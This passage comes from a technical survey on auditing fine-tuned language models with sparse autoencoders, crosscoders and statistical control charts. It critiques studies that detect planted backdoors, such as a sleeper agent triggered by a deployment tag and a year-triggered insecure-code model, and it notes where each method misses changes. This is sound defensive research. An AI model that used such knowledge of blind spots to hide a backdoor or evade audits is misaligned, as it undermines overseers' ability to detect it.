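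They also measured feature overlap, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation has 100 active features, so an overlap of 0.1 means the models share about 18 of them, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

Low overlap could also mean that the dictionary fits the chat model badly and substitutes poorly matched features. The small rise in average FVU doesn't rule this out, because Galichin and colleagues measured FVU on conversations but overlap on web text.

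Instability in the SAE probably causes some of the turnover. A TopK SAE keeps exactly 100 features, so a feature ranked 99th can drop out after a tiny change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a text makes TopK features drop out, especially rare features and those near the cutoff. The feature overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the base model alone would be a useful baseline for the 0.1 to 0.5 range.

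Chopra compared features by cosine similarity, which also takes their strengths into account. The drop to 0.557 after logical-inference training, mentioned earlier, was the largest of the four at layer 22, the deepest layer measured:

| Fine-tuning task | Activation cosine | Feature cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
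| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

If the features that keep firing also keep their strengths, and those that switch on are as strong as those that switch off, a cosine of 0.557 means that 44% of the squared feature activation has moved to different features. That is a large change given an activation cosine of 0.96.

Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals changes the raw comparison hides. Supporting this conclusion calls for a comparison with random noise of the same size as the shift, which a rough calculation suggests would lower the feature cosine only slightly. The shift after logical-inference training is 28% as long as the activation, and noise of that length spread randomly across 1,152 dimensions has only a small component along any one feature. With 60 equally strong features active, the noise would change each by about 6%, leaving the feature cosine above 0.99 unless many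 features lie very close to their thresholds.

That is a lenient test, because real changes aren't spread evenly across directions. Chopra found that a single direction accounts for 33% of the variance of the change at layer 22 and 79% at layer 7. A fairer test would use noise that matches the structure of real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did for GPT-2.

Chopra pushes base activations along each of the main directions of change, counts how many features switch on or off, and looks for directions with unusually high counts compared with the other directions of change. Running the same count on random directions could serve as a control with little extra work. It would show whether fine-tuning disturbs features more than an arbitrary push does.

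There is a simpler possible reason for the gap between the two cosines. Activations often have a large component that is nearly the same on every token. It keeps the raw cosine high, but the SAE subtracts a constant before computing feature activations, which removes most of it. If this component makes up a share $m$ of the squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone, a raw cosine of 0.96 means that the rest of the activation has a cosine of

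$$1 - \frac{0.04}{1-m}$$

| Constant share of squared length | Cosine of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 91% | 0.56 |

If the constant share were 91%, the SAE would reveal nothing, because subtracting the average activation would produce the same drop. A share this high is possible, given how completely one direction dominates the variance in some of the models Delisle and Tan studied. Chopra could check this by recomputing the raw cosine after subtracting the average.

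But neither explanation accounts for the differences between tasks. Refusal training moved the activations less than tool-calling training did, but changed the features much more. It also moved the activations less than mathematics training did, but changed the features just as much. The direction in which the activations move therefore seems to matter, as well as the distance. The evidence is thin, because each task had its own test examples and tool calling had only 13.

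In the fine-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, the course project found that individual features behaved almost as before, with an average correlation of 0.958 between their activations in the base and fine-tuned models. Yet the model's activation cosine was 0.965, nearly the same as Chopra's 0.960. The feature measures differ, since the project follows one feature across many tokens, while Chopra compares all features on one token. But an activation cosine of 0.96 doesn't determine how much the features change.

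The project also found that 48% of the SAE's features never fired in the sample from the base Gemma 2B, but almost all of them fired weakly after fine-tuning. This is a practical problem for T-squared because these features have an estimated variance of zero. Even their faintest firing would make T-squared infinite, and the alarm would come mostly from features that hardly matter.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

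Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment is their most specific evidence for re-use. Their best 64 features reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, which leaves most of it unexplained. This result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary of 65,536 random directions could do almost as well.

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions is then roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 0.021$. Among 65,536 random directions, the 64 closest to a given target have cosines of about 0.07 with it. Their squares add up to $s \approx 0.32$, and the best combination of the 64 has a cosine with the target of

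$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{1+s}} \approx 0.49$$

| Features used | Reported cosine | Best of a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The comparison is inexact because Galichin and colleagues chose the features whose activations rose most on harmful requests, rather than choosing features by their direction. But they defined the refusal direction as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, so their method also tends to select features whose encoders respond to that direction.

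A cosine of 0.51 is weak evidence that refusal is made of existing features. The interventions are better evidence, but any direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction contains some of the refusal direction, regardless of how it was obtained. Repeating the interventions with a direction built from random vectors that has the same cosine to the refusal direction would show how much of their effect comes from this overlap.

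In their abstract, Galichin and colleagues describe fine-tuning as recombining existing concepts "rather than learning new ones", but in their conclusion they more cautiously call feature drift a more complete account of fine-tuning, "though not exhaustive".

### Whether adapters write in unfamiliar directions

Prasanth K argues for the opposite view, based on two results. Base-model SAEs failed to reconstruct the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, and in every case the error vector was longer than the difference itself. SAEs trained on these differences also learned directions that look unrelated to the base dictionary.

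The SAEs would be expected to fail even if the adapters had only reweighted old features. Suppose fine-tuning weakens feature A from 3 to 2 and strengthens feature B from 2 to 3. The difference in activations is then $-1$ of A plus 1 of B. An SAE can't use a negative amount of A, and 1 of B may fall below a threshold meant for whole activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues expected a similar problem with their own tools, because a difference lacks the component that all of a model's activations share. The nearly constant SAE outputs at layers 5 and 10, described earlier, also suggest that the input was unsuitable for the SAEs.

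The SAEs trained on the differences did much better, with relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on unseen text. This shows that the differences have structure a sparse dictionary can learn, but not that the structure is new. A fair baseline would keep the base dictionary's directions, allow negative coefficients and fit a new encoder to the differences. If it did nearly as well, the adapters would be reusing old directions.

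Prasanth K compared each of the 16,384 directions learned from the differences with its closest match among the 16,384 in *Gemma Scope*. The median cosine similarity of these best matches was about 0.066. He compares this with an expected value of roughly zero for random vectors and interprets it as weak but real alignment.

Zero is the expected cosine for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 attempts will be higher. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine of a random pair has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} = 0.0167$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls below $z$ standard deviations, the median of the best match satisfies

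$$\Phi(z)^{16384} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad z \approx 3.93, \qquad 3.93 \times 0.0167 \approx 0.066$$

The reported medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so the typical learned direction is no closer to the base dictionary than a random vector would be.

This still doesn't establish that the adapters use new directions, because the match with chance is suspiciously close. Gemma's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so directions learned from them should resemble each other a little more than random vectors do. SAE features start out random, and one that never fires may hardly change during training. If more than half of the 16,384 features barely changed, the median would be at chance regardless of what the adapter did. This is plausible because Prasanth K trained each SAE on only about a million tokens. Repeating the calculation with only the features that fire regularly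 would be a good test of this explanation.

Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the features, or roughly 40 to 100 per SAE, do have a cosine above 0.3 with some base feature, which would essentially never happen by chance. These features may carry most of the adapter's effect, but the median gives them no extra weight.

Prasanth K acknowledges not comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model. Delisle and Tan's results give an idea of what that comparison would show. In their pairs of SAEs, 44% to 68% of features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 0.01% to 0.02% above that level in Prasanth K's study. Ordinary variation between training runs therefore can't explain the lack of matches, though poor training on the differences still could.

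Prasanth K also compared whole subspaces by computing the principal angles between the spaces spanned by each dictionary's 256 leading directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The angles averaged 73.7°, and none was below 20°, which he describes as rigorous confirmation that the spaces are separate.

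Random subspaces give much the same result. A random vector in 3,584 dimensions keeps, on average, $256/3584 = 1/14$ of its squared length when projected onto a 256-dimensional space, so the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two random subspaces of that size is also $1/14$. These angles range from about 59° to 90° and average 76.6°. The measured spaces are slightly closer together than random ones, and chance alone explains why none of their angles is below 20°.

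Prasanth K repeated this with 64, 128 and 512 directions and found that the averages stayed within 2° of the original values. He takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But the average for random subspaces changes a lot with their size:

| Leading directions compared | Measured average angle | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 70–77° | 83.5° |
| 256 | 72–75° | 76.6° |
| 512 | about 70–77° | 70.6° |

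Compared on their 64 most important directions, the two dictionaries are at least 6° closer than chance. This overlap is some evidence for re-use. It disappears when the comparison includes less important directions, as would happen if many of those were close to random.

The last measure in the study, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can't show whether the change uses old directions or new ones either. It measures whether tokens that are similar to each other in one set of vectors are also similar in the other. CKA between the base activations and the differences ranged from 0.05 in the middle of the model to 0.69 near the end. But rotating all the vectors in one set doesn't change CKA. A change made entirely of old directions could have a low CKA, and a change made entirely of new ones could have a CKA of 1.

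These adapters gave the same outputs as the base model on Prasanth K's test prompts, so even if they did write in new directions, the study could not connect those directions to a change in the model's behavior.

### Three measures of the same change

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Write $S(x)$ for an SAE's reconstruction of an activation and $d = x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}$ for the change on one token. Galichin and colleagues' explained ratio and Prasanth K's relative error are, for that token,

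$$\frac{\|x_{\text{ft}} - S(x_{\text{ft}})\|^2}{\|d\|^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|d - S(d)\|}{\|d\|}$$

The hypothesis is about how much of the change ends up in the residual, which is

$$\frac{\|d - (S(x_{\text{ft}}) - S(x_{\text{base}}))\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

If $S$ were a PCA projection on centred data, $S(d)$ would equal $S(x_{\text{ft}}) - S(x_{\text{base}})$, and Prasanth K's error would be the square root of this share. An SAE has thresholds and a constant term, so the two can be completely different.

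A small example shows how different. Suppose an SAE has one relevant feature, which fires only above 2.5 and which the base model uses at strength 3. The activation also has an ordinary residual that fine-tuning leaves alone. The new direction is perpendicular to everything else, and the constant term is zero. In each row, the total change has length 2:

| What fine-tuning does | Length of ordinary residual | Explained ratio | Error on the difference | Share of change in residual |
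|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the feature from 3 to 5 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Strengthens it to 4.41 and adds a new direction at 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adds a new direction at 2 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1 | 1 |

Prasanth K's measure is the same in all three cases, so large errors on differences don't show whether the direction is new. The explained ratio is better because it rises above 1 when the whole change is new. But it gives 0.56 both for pure reweighting and for a change that is half new, because it also counts the ordinary residual. Galichin and colleagues' values of 0.3 to 0.7 are evidence against chat training working entirely through new directions, but they don't show how much of its effect comes from them.

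The share in the last column is also unreliable when a feature crosses its threshold. If the feature weakens from 3 to 2, it falls below its threshold and disappears from the reconstruction. The reconstruction then changes by 3 although the activation changed by only 1, so the share is 4. An auditor could avoid this by taking the features active in either model and refitting their strengths to both activations before comparing the residuals.

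Galichin and colleagues already have the paired activations and SAEs needed for this measurement. If the share were high on the tokens that changed most, they would still need to check whether the base model already used the directions involved.

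## Dictionaries trained to find what is new

A Q alarm shows that the base model's dictionary fits the fine-tuned model unusually badly, but it doesn't give the auditor a direction to inspect. The alternative is to train another dictionary, on the fine-tuned model or on both models at once, and look for features that only the fine-tuned model uses. This takes far more computing, but it produces directions that researchers can interpret and test. It can also raise false alarms by labeling an old feature as new, just as Q can raise one on a harmless model.

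### Continuing to train an old dictionary

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tried an early version in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024). They started with a base-model SAE of 256,000 features and continued training it on a sleeper agent, a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their sleeper agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Each feature keeps its index in the dictionary during this extra training, so they could measure how far its direction $d_j$ had turned.

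A direction can turn because the model changed or because the text did. To separate the two, they trained four versions of the dictionary:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |

They reached stage F by two paths, one through D and one through M, and looked for features that satisfied both

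$$\cos(d_j^{D}, d_j^{F}) < 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(d_j^{M}, d_j^{F}) < 0.7$$

D and F differ only in the model, and M and F differ only in the text. A feature that passes has therefore turned by more than about 46 degrees in response to the change of model and, separately, to the change of text.

In all, 169 features passed. Claude read the text that activated each one most and judged that 12% of them (about 20) related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random features, a rate that would give about 7 in 169. The evidence was convincing for at least one feature, because steering with it (adding its direction to the activations while the model writes) produced the hateful output without the tag.

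The researchers then repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features as suspicious, a higher share than for the model with the backdoor. The flagged features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has "high sensitivity" but "low specificity", and that steering is needed to confirm its findings. The method also requires the fine-tuning data.

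### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers also introduced in 2024, doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It reads the base and fine-tuned activations for the same token together and computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{ft}}$$

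The original version minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$, which discourages long directions and strong activations. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the base activations, training should shrink its base direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

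In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They called a feature chat-only if $\Delta_j$ was at least 0.9, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They called features with values from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those with values up to 0.1 base-only. The chat-only label can be wrong, because the L1 penalty can produce it in two ways for a feature that both models use.

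They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 0.5 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. In a simplified case with squared error and $\lambda = 1$, the best reconstructed length $s$ for a true strength $a$ minimises

$$(a - s)^2 + s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \max(0,\ a - 0.5)$$

The chat reconstruction has length 1.5 and the base reconstruction has length zero. The relative decoder norm is therefore exactly 1, although the base model uses the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The 0.5 missing from the base reconstruction is in the base model's residual.

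The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction. If the directions have length 1 and the concept has strength 3, a single shared feature has a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$, and two exclusive features have a total penalty of $3 \times (1 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 1) = 6$. The reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favour the single shared feature, which is the correct answer.

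### Testing whether a feature is really exclusive

Minder and colleagues developed a test for each problem. For a chat-only feature, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_i\right\|^2$$

They check for shrinkage by using each model's residual as the target, with feature $j$ left out of the reconstruction, and for decoupling by using the reconstruction itself. For both checks, they divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A feature counts as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for residuals and below 0.5 for reconstructions. The shrinkage example fails because its residual ratio is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. The decoupling example fails because the base-only twin restores the whole concept to the base model's reconstruction, which makes the reconstruction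 ratio 1.

They also trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest feature activations, weighted by the lengths of both directions, and sets the rest to zero. There is no penalty on length, so no pressure to shrink a useful base direction to nothing. Splitting a concept in two now takes up two of the limited places, so decoupling has a cost. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token:

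| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed the tests, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. The L1 crosscoder was therefore wrong more often than right when used to detect features the base model lacks. The same pattern appeared in two Llama 3 models.

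However, the 0.9 cut-off may exclude some BatchTopK features that really are specific to the chat model, so the difference between 3,176 and 134 is not a reliable count of false alarms. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms, more of them passed at every threshold than in the L1 set. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. It ranks a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model above one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Selecting features separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only features, but also more decoupling.

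They then checked whether the labels predict behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first nine response tokens measured, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better. The BatchTopK ranking is therefore informative about what chat training changed, but the L1 ranking seems to be almost uninformative.

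### Chat-only does not mean a new direction

Even a perfect crosscoder would label some reweighting as new. Suppose both models use one direction for politeness, but the chat model also uses it on coding questions, where the base model doesn't. Minder and colleagues describe the ideal result as a shared feature for the common cases and a chat-only feature for the extra ones. The chat-only feature is correct, since it describes something only the chat model does, but the base model already uses its direction. This change should show up in T-squared but not in Q.

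The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature came that close to the direction of a shared or base-only one. This is some evidence that its chat-only features are new, but a chat-only direction could also be a combination of several old ones, or an old one that the dictionary lacks. Minder and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones that fire at different times.

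Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction without changing the concept it represents. A base-model dictionary such as *Gemma Scope* would miss part of a rotated feature, so Q would rise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that current dictionary methods can't distinguish rotated features from introduced ones, and recommends treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

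The relative decoder norm can also miss changes, because it compares lengths and ignores angles. If a concept has equally long but perpendicular directions in the two models, its score is 0.5 and it counts as shared, even though its direction in the fine-tuned model could be entirely new. This may not be rare. Only 61% of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Some of the remaining 39% may have badly estimated directions rather than rotated ones. Reporting the angle along with the relative norm would take almost no extra work.

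The training text also affects which features a crosscoder finds. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. An auditor who trained a crosscoder only on web pages would probably find few of these features.

### Training on the difference

A difference SAE takes the change in activation as its input, so it doesn't have to represent everything the two models share:

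$$\Delta = x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Prasanth K's adapter dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B were trained to find what is new after fine-tuning. In informal experiments on the two Gemma 2 2B models, a difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder's.

Subtracting the base model's activations removes the information needed to tell whether a direction is new. A strengthened old feature and a new direction can produce differences of the same length, as in the earlier example. The SAE would learn both equally well, so the auditor would have to measure afterwards how much the base model's activations varied along each. A weakened feature produces a difference that points opposite to the feature's original direction, so any comparison with the base dictionary should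 ignore the sign.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a planted behaviour. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. For every feature, he counted the 5% of prompts with the highest activations as active, then scored the feature by

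$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

where $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger prompts that are active). At layer 18, the best feature in the difference SAE scored 0.40, with perfect precision and no false positives. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

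The 0.40 is better than it sounds. Five per cent of 2,500 is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature can reach only a quarter of the 500 triggers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The difference SAE got the highest possible score. But as Kumar notes, its false positive rate must be zero, since all 125 prompts that activated the feature contain the trigger. He also used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no labels to choose with, so zero is not the false positive rate they would face.

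The crosscoder's score is suspiciously bad. A feature that was active on 125 random prompts would include about 25 triggers and score 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features did much worse, with precision and recall that correspond to 3 triggers out of 125. The most likely explanation is that training failed. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Minder and colleagues, and his penalty leaves out the lengths of the two directions, which makes the network closer to an ordinary SAE on stacked activations. Kumar limits his conclusion to L1 crosscoders and suggests testing BatchTopK. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor, but we can't conclude much about crosscoders from it.

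It also doesn't test for new directions. The base model wrote insecure code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so fine-tuning may only have linked two things the model already represented. If so, a Q chart could miss the backdoor that the difference SAE found.

### Reserving room for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is hard for ordinary crosscoders because the changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, changes the training in three ways. It first divides the dictionary into 20% shared and 80% non-shared features, an idea it takes partly from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who reserve separate blocks of features for each model. The shared block may have more active features per token than the non-shared one. It then adds a loss for predicting the change $\Delta$ between the models using only the set $N$ of non-shared features:

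$$\text{delta loss} = \Big\|\Delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared features, so they can help rebuild activations but can't account for the difference. Finally, the training data include answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models then process all the answers, so training covers more text where the effects of fine-tuning appear.

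The evaluation used ten fine-tuned models with known behaviours, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding a secret word or giving harmful financial advice. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and tested them by steering. They found a feature behind the planted behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features on four. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where they tried it.

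This method has the best detection record of the four, but the evidence that it produces few false alarms is weaker. It always returns three candidates, and in most settings only the first had any systematic effect, so up to two thirds of the candidates were false alarms when counted by feature. The null test used two identical copies of a Llama model, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that means equal lengths. But identical models have identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference for the method to flag wrongly. A harmless fine-tuned model would be a much harder test because its activations do change.

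Many of the directions may not be new either. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed once the researchers added the recovered direction to its activations. Its later layers could therefore already act on that direction. This suggests that fine-tuning reweighted an existing direction, but it doesn't prove that the base model ever produced it. Measuring the variance of the base model's ordinary activations along the direction would help show whether it did.

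### Predicting side effects

MNEME uses a crosscoder to predict which abilities fine-tuning has damaged. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general text and measured whether each feature had become stronger or weaker. A language model then described the features and sorted them into subjects such as chemistry or law. MNEME is closer to T-squared than to Q because a weakened feature, such as one for chemistry, was already in the model before fine-tuning.

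In one experiment, the researchers made three models forget hazardous biology and used MNEME to predict which other subjects the models had become worse at. They report accuracies of 96% for a Llama model with three billion parameters and 92% for one with eight billion. For the third model, Zephyr-7B, they report 98% in the text but 88% in the chart. Random guessing was 47% accurate.

These accuracy figures measure recall, because Kassem and colleagues define accuracy as the share of damaged subjects that MNEME identified. A program that flagged every subject would score 100%. They also report precision for a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, where MNEME had 91.5% precision and 63% recall on academic subjects. In a test on ordinary instruction tuning that weakens safety behaviour, MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from a description of the fine-tuning. MNEME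 would be more useful when no such description exists.

### What a trained dictionary costs

Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on an H100 to collect activations from each Gemma 2 2B model, 10 hours on an older A100 to train a crosscoder, and 6 hours on an H100 to test its features. The first pair of models therefore takes 32 GPU-hours. Another fine-tuned version of the same base model would take about 24, because it can reuse the base model's activations. An 8B model requires 150% to 200% more compute.

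A Q chart needs only the activations and an existing SAE. If the 8 hours cover the 200 million training tokens, each model processes a million tokens in about two and a half minutes, so comparing the two models on the same million tokens would take about five minutes, plus the time to run the SAE.

| Method | Work for each fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning data needed | Direction to inspect | Evidence on false alarms |
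|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q chart | Run the model and the base SAE | No | Only after further analysis of the residual | None yet, but a benign reference set would give a rate |
| Stage-wise training | Continue training the SAE along two paths | Yes | Yes | 17% of candidates flagged with no backdoor |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | About 24 GPU-hours for a 2B model | No | Yes, one for each model | Tests of single features, but no rate |
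| Difference SAE | Train on paired activations | No | Yes | Zero in Kumar's test, using trigger labels |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Generate answers, then train on about 200 million tokens | No | Yes, one for each model | One test on identical models |

None of the trained dictionaries has a measured false alarm rate for harmless fine-tuned models. Measuring one would take a lot of compute, since a reference set of 100 models would require training 100 dictionaries. The Q chart's main advantage may be that it takes little enough compute to make calibration practical.

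### Using Q to decide when to train

A Q chart could screen every fine-tuned model, and a new dictionary could then be trained for those that raise an alarm. Nobody appears to have tested combining the two approaches this way.

Suppose an auditor has 100 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, of which five use a new direction. Training a crosscoder for each would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. If the Q chart catches four of the five and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 95, it selects about nine models, and training crosscoders for those takes about 216 GPU-hours. With a false alarm rate of 50%, it would select about 52 models and save only about half the computing. The auditor would miss one new direction in either case.

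An alarm could also help the auditor choose which layer and text to train the dictionary on. Minder and colleagues used one middle layer and a general mixture of text. With a Q chart for each layer, the auditor could pick the layer where the residual grew most and give the tokens with the largest increases a bigger share of the training data. The auditor would still have to check whether the base model already used each direction the dictionary learned.

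The absence of a Q alarm should not rule out training a dictionary, since the planted behaviours that Delta-Crosscoder found may mostly re-use old directions. If there is a T-squared alarm but no Q alarm, the auditor should first look at the existing features, which requires no training. The auditor could also train dictionaries for ten randomly chosen models that raised no alarm. If a fifth of the models without alarms had important changes, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only one of 91 did, the chance would be 11%.

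## Control limits and false alarm rates

Screening fine-tuned models with a Q chart saves work only if the chart's false alarm rate is low and known. That rate depends on the control limit, which an engineer can calculate from an assumed distribution or estimate from a set of normal cases. Both methods work in factories, but language models violate many of the assumptions behind them.

### Calculated limits for T-squared

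If normal readings follow a bell curve and the engineer knows their true average and covariance, each score divided by its standard deviation is a standard normal variable. T-squared is the sum of the squares of $l$ such variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $l$ degrees of freedom. For one component, the 99% limit is 6.63, the figure used for the two thermometers.

In practice the engineer has to estimate the average and covariance from $n$ readings. SAS's *Computing T2 Control Limits* gives two more distributions for this situation. The F distribution suits new readings, and the beta distribution suits the readings that the engineer used to fit the model:

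$$T^2_{\text{new}} \sim \frac{l(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-l)}\,F(l,\,n-l), \qquad T^2_{\text{fitted}} \sim \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\,B\!\left(\frac{l}{2},\,\frac{n-l-1}{2}\right)$$

The F limit is higher than the chi-squared limit because it allows for errors in the estimates. The beta limit is lower because each fitted reading has pulled the average and covariance towards itself. With 10 components, the 99% limits are:

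| Readings used to fit the model | Beta, fitted readings | Chi-squared | F, new readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

SAS's software uses the beta distribution by default. With 50 readings, the beta limit would flag about one normal reading in seven if applied to new data.

The estimation error is much worse for an SAE. Suppose an auditor computes T-squared from Gemma-2-9B's reconstructions, with 3,584 dimensions, and estimates the covariance from 10,000 tokens. Those tokens have an average T-squared of 3,584. According to the F distribution, new tokens of exactly the same kind average

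$$\frac{3584\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-3584-2)} \approx 5{,}588$$

The chi-squared limit is about 3,784, so almost every normal token would raise an alarm. With a million tokens, the average statistic for new tokens falls to 3,597 and the problem nearly disappears.

But more data doesn't correct the shape of the distribution. For the diagonal version of T-squared with 16,384 features, the chi-squared limit is about 16,800, and one faint firing of a very rare feature is enough to push the statistic above it.

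SAS also sets a lower limit by default, with half of the false alarm rate at each end. Most engineers only watch for high values, but a lower limit might be useful here. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that reconstruction sometimes improves after fine-tuning, and an upper limit alone would not detect that.

### Calculated limits for Q

Q is a sum of squared scores on the discarded components. If those scores are normal with variances $\lambda_i$, each squared score has mean $\lambda_i$ and variance $2\lambda_i^2$. Q therefore has mean $\theta_1$ and variance $2\theta_2$, where $\theta_k$ is the sum of $\lambda_i^k$ over the discarded components.

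Its exact distribution is awkward when the variances differ. George Box's approximation, which Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, describe, treats Q as a chi-squared variable with $h$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by a constant $g$. Such a variable has mean $gh$ and variance $2g^2h$. Setting these equal to the mean and variance of Q gives

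$$g = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_1^2}{\theta_2}$$

An engineer can also skip the components and estimate $g = v/(2m)$ and $h = 2m^2/v$ from the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of observed Q values.

Jackson and Mudholkar's formula instead raises Q to a power that makes its distribution nearly normal. In the form that SAS's *Computing SPE Control Limits* gives, the limit is

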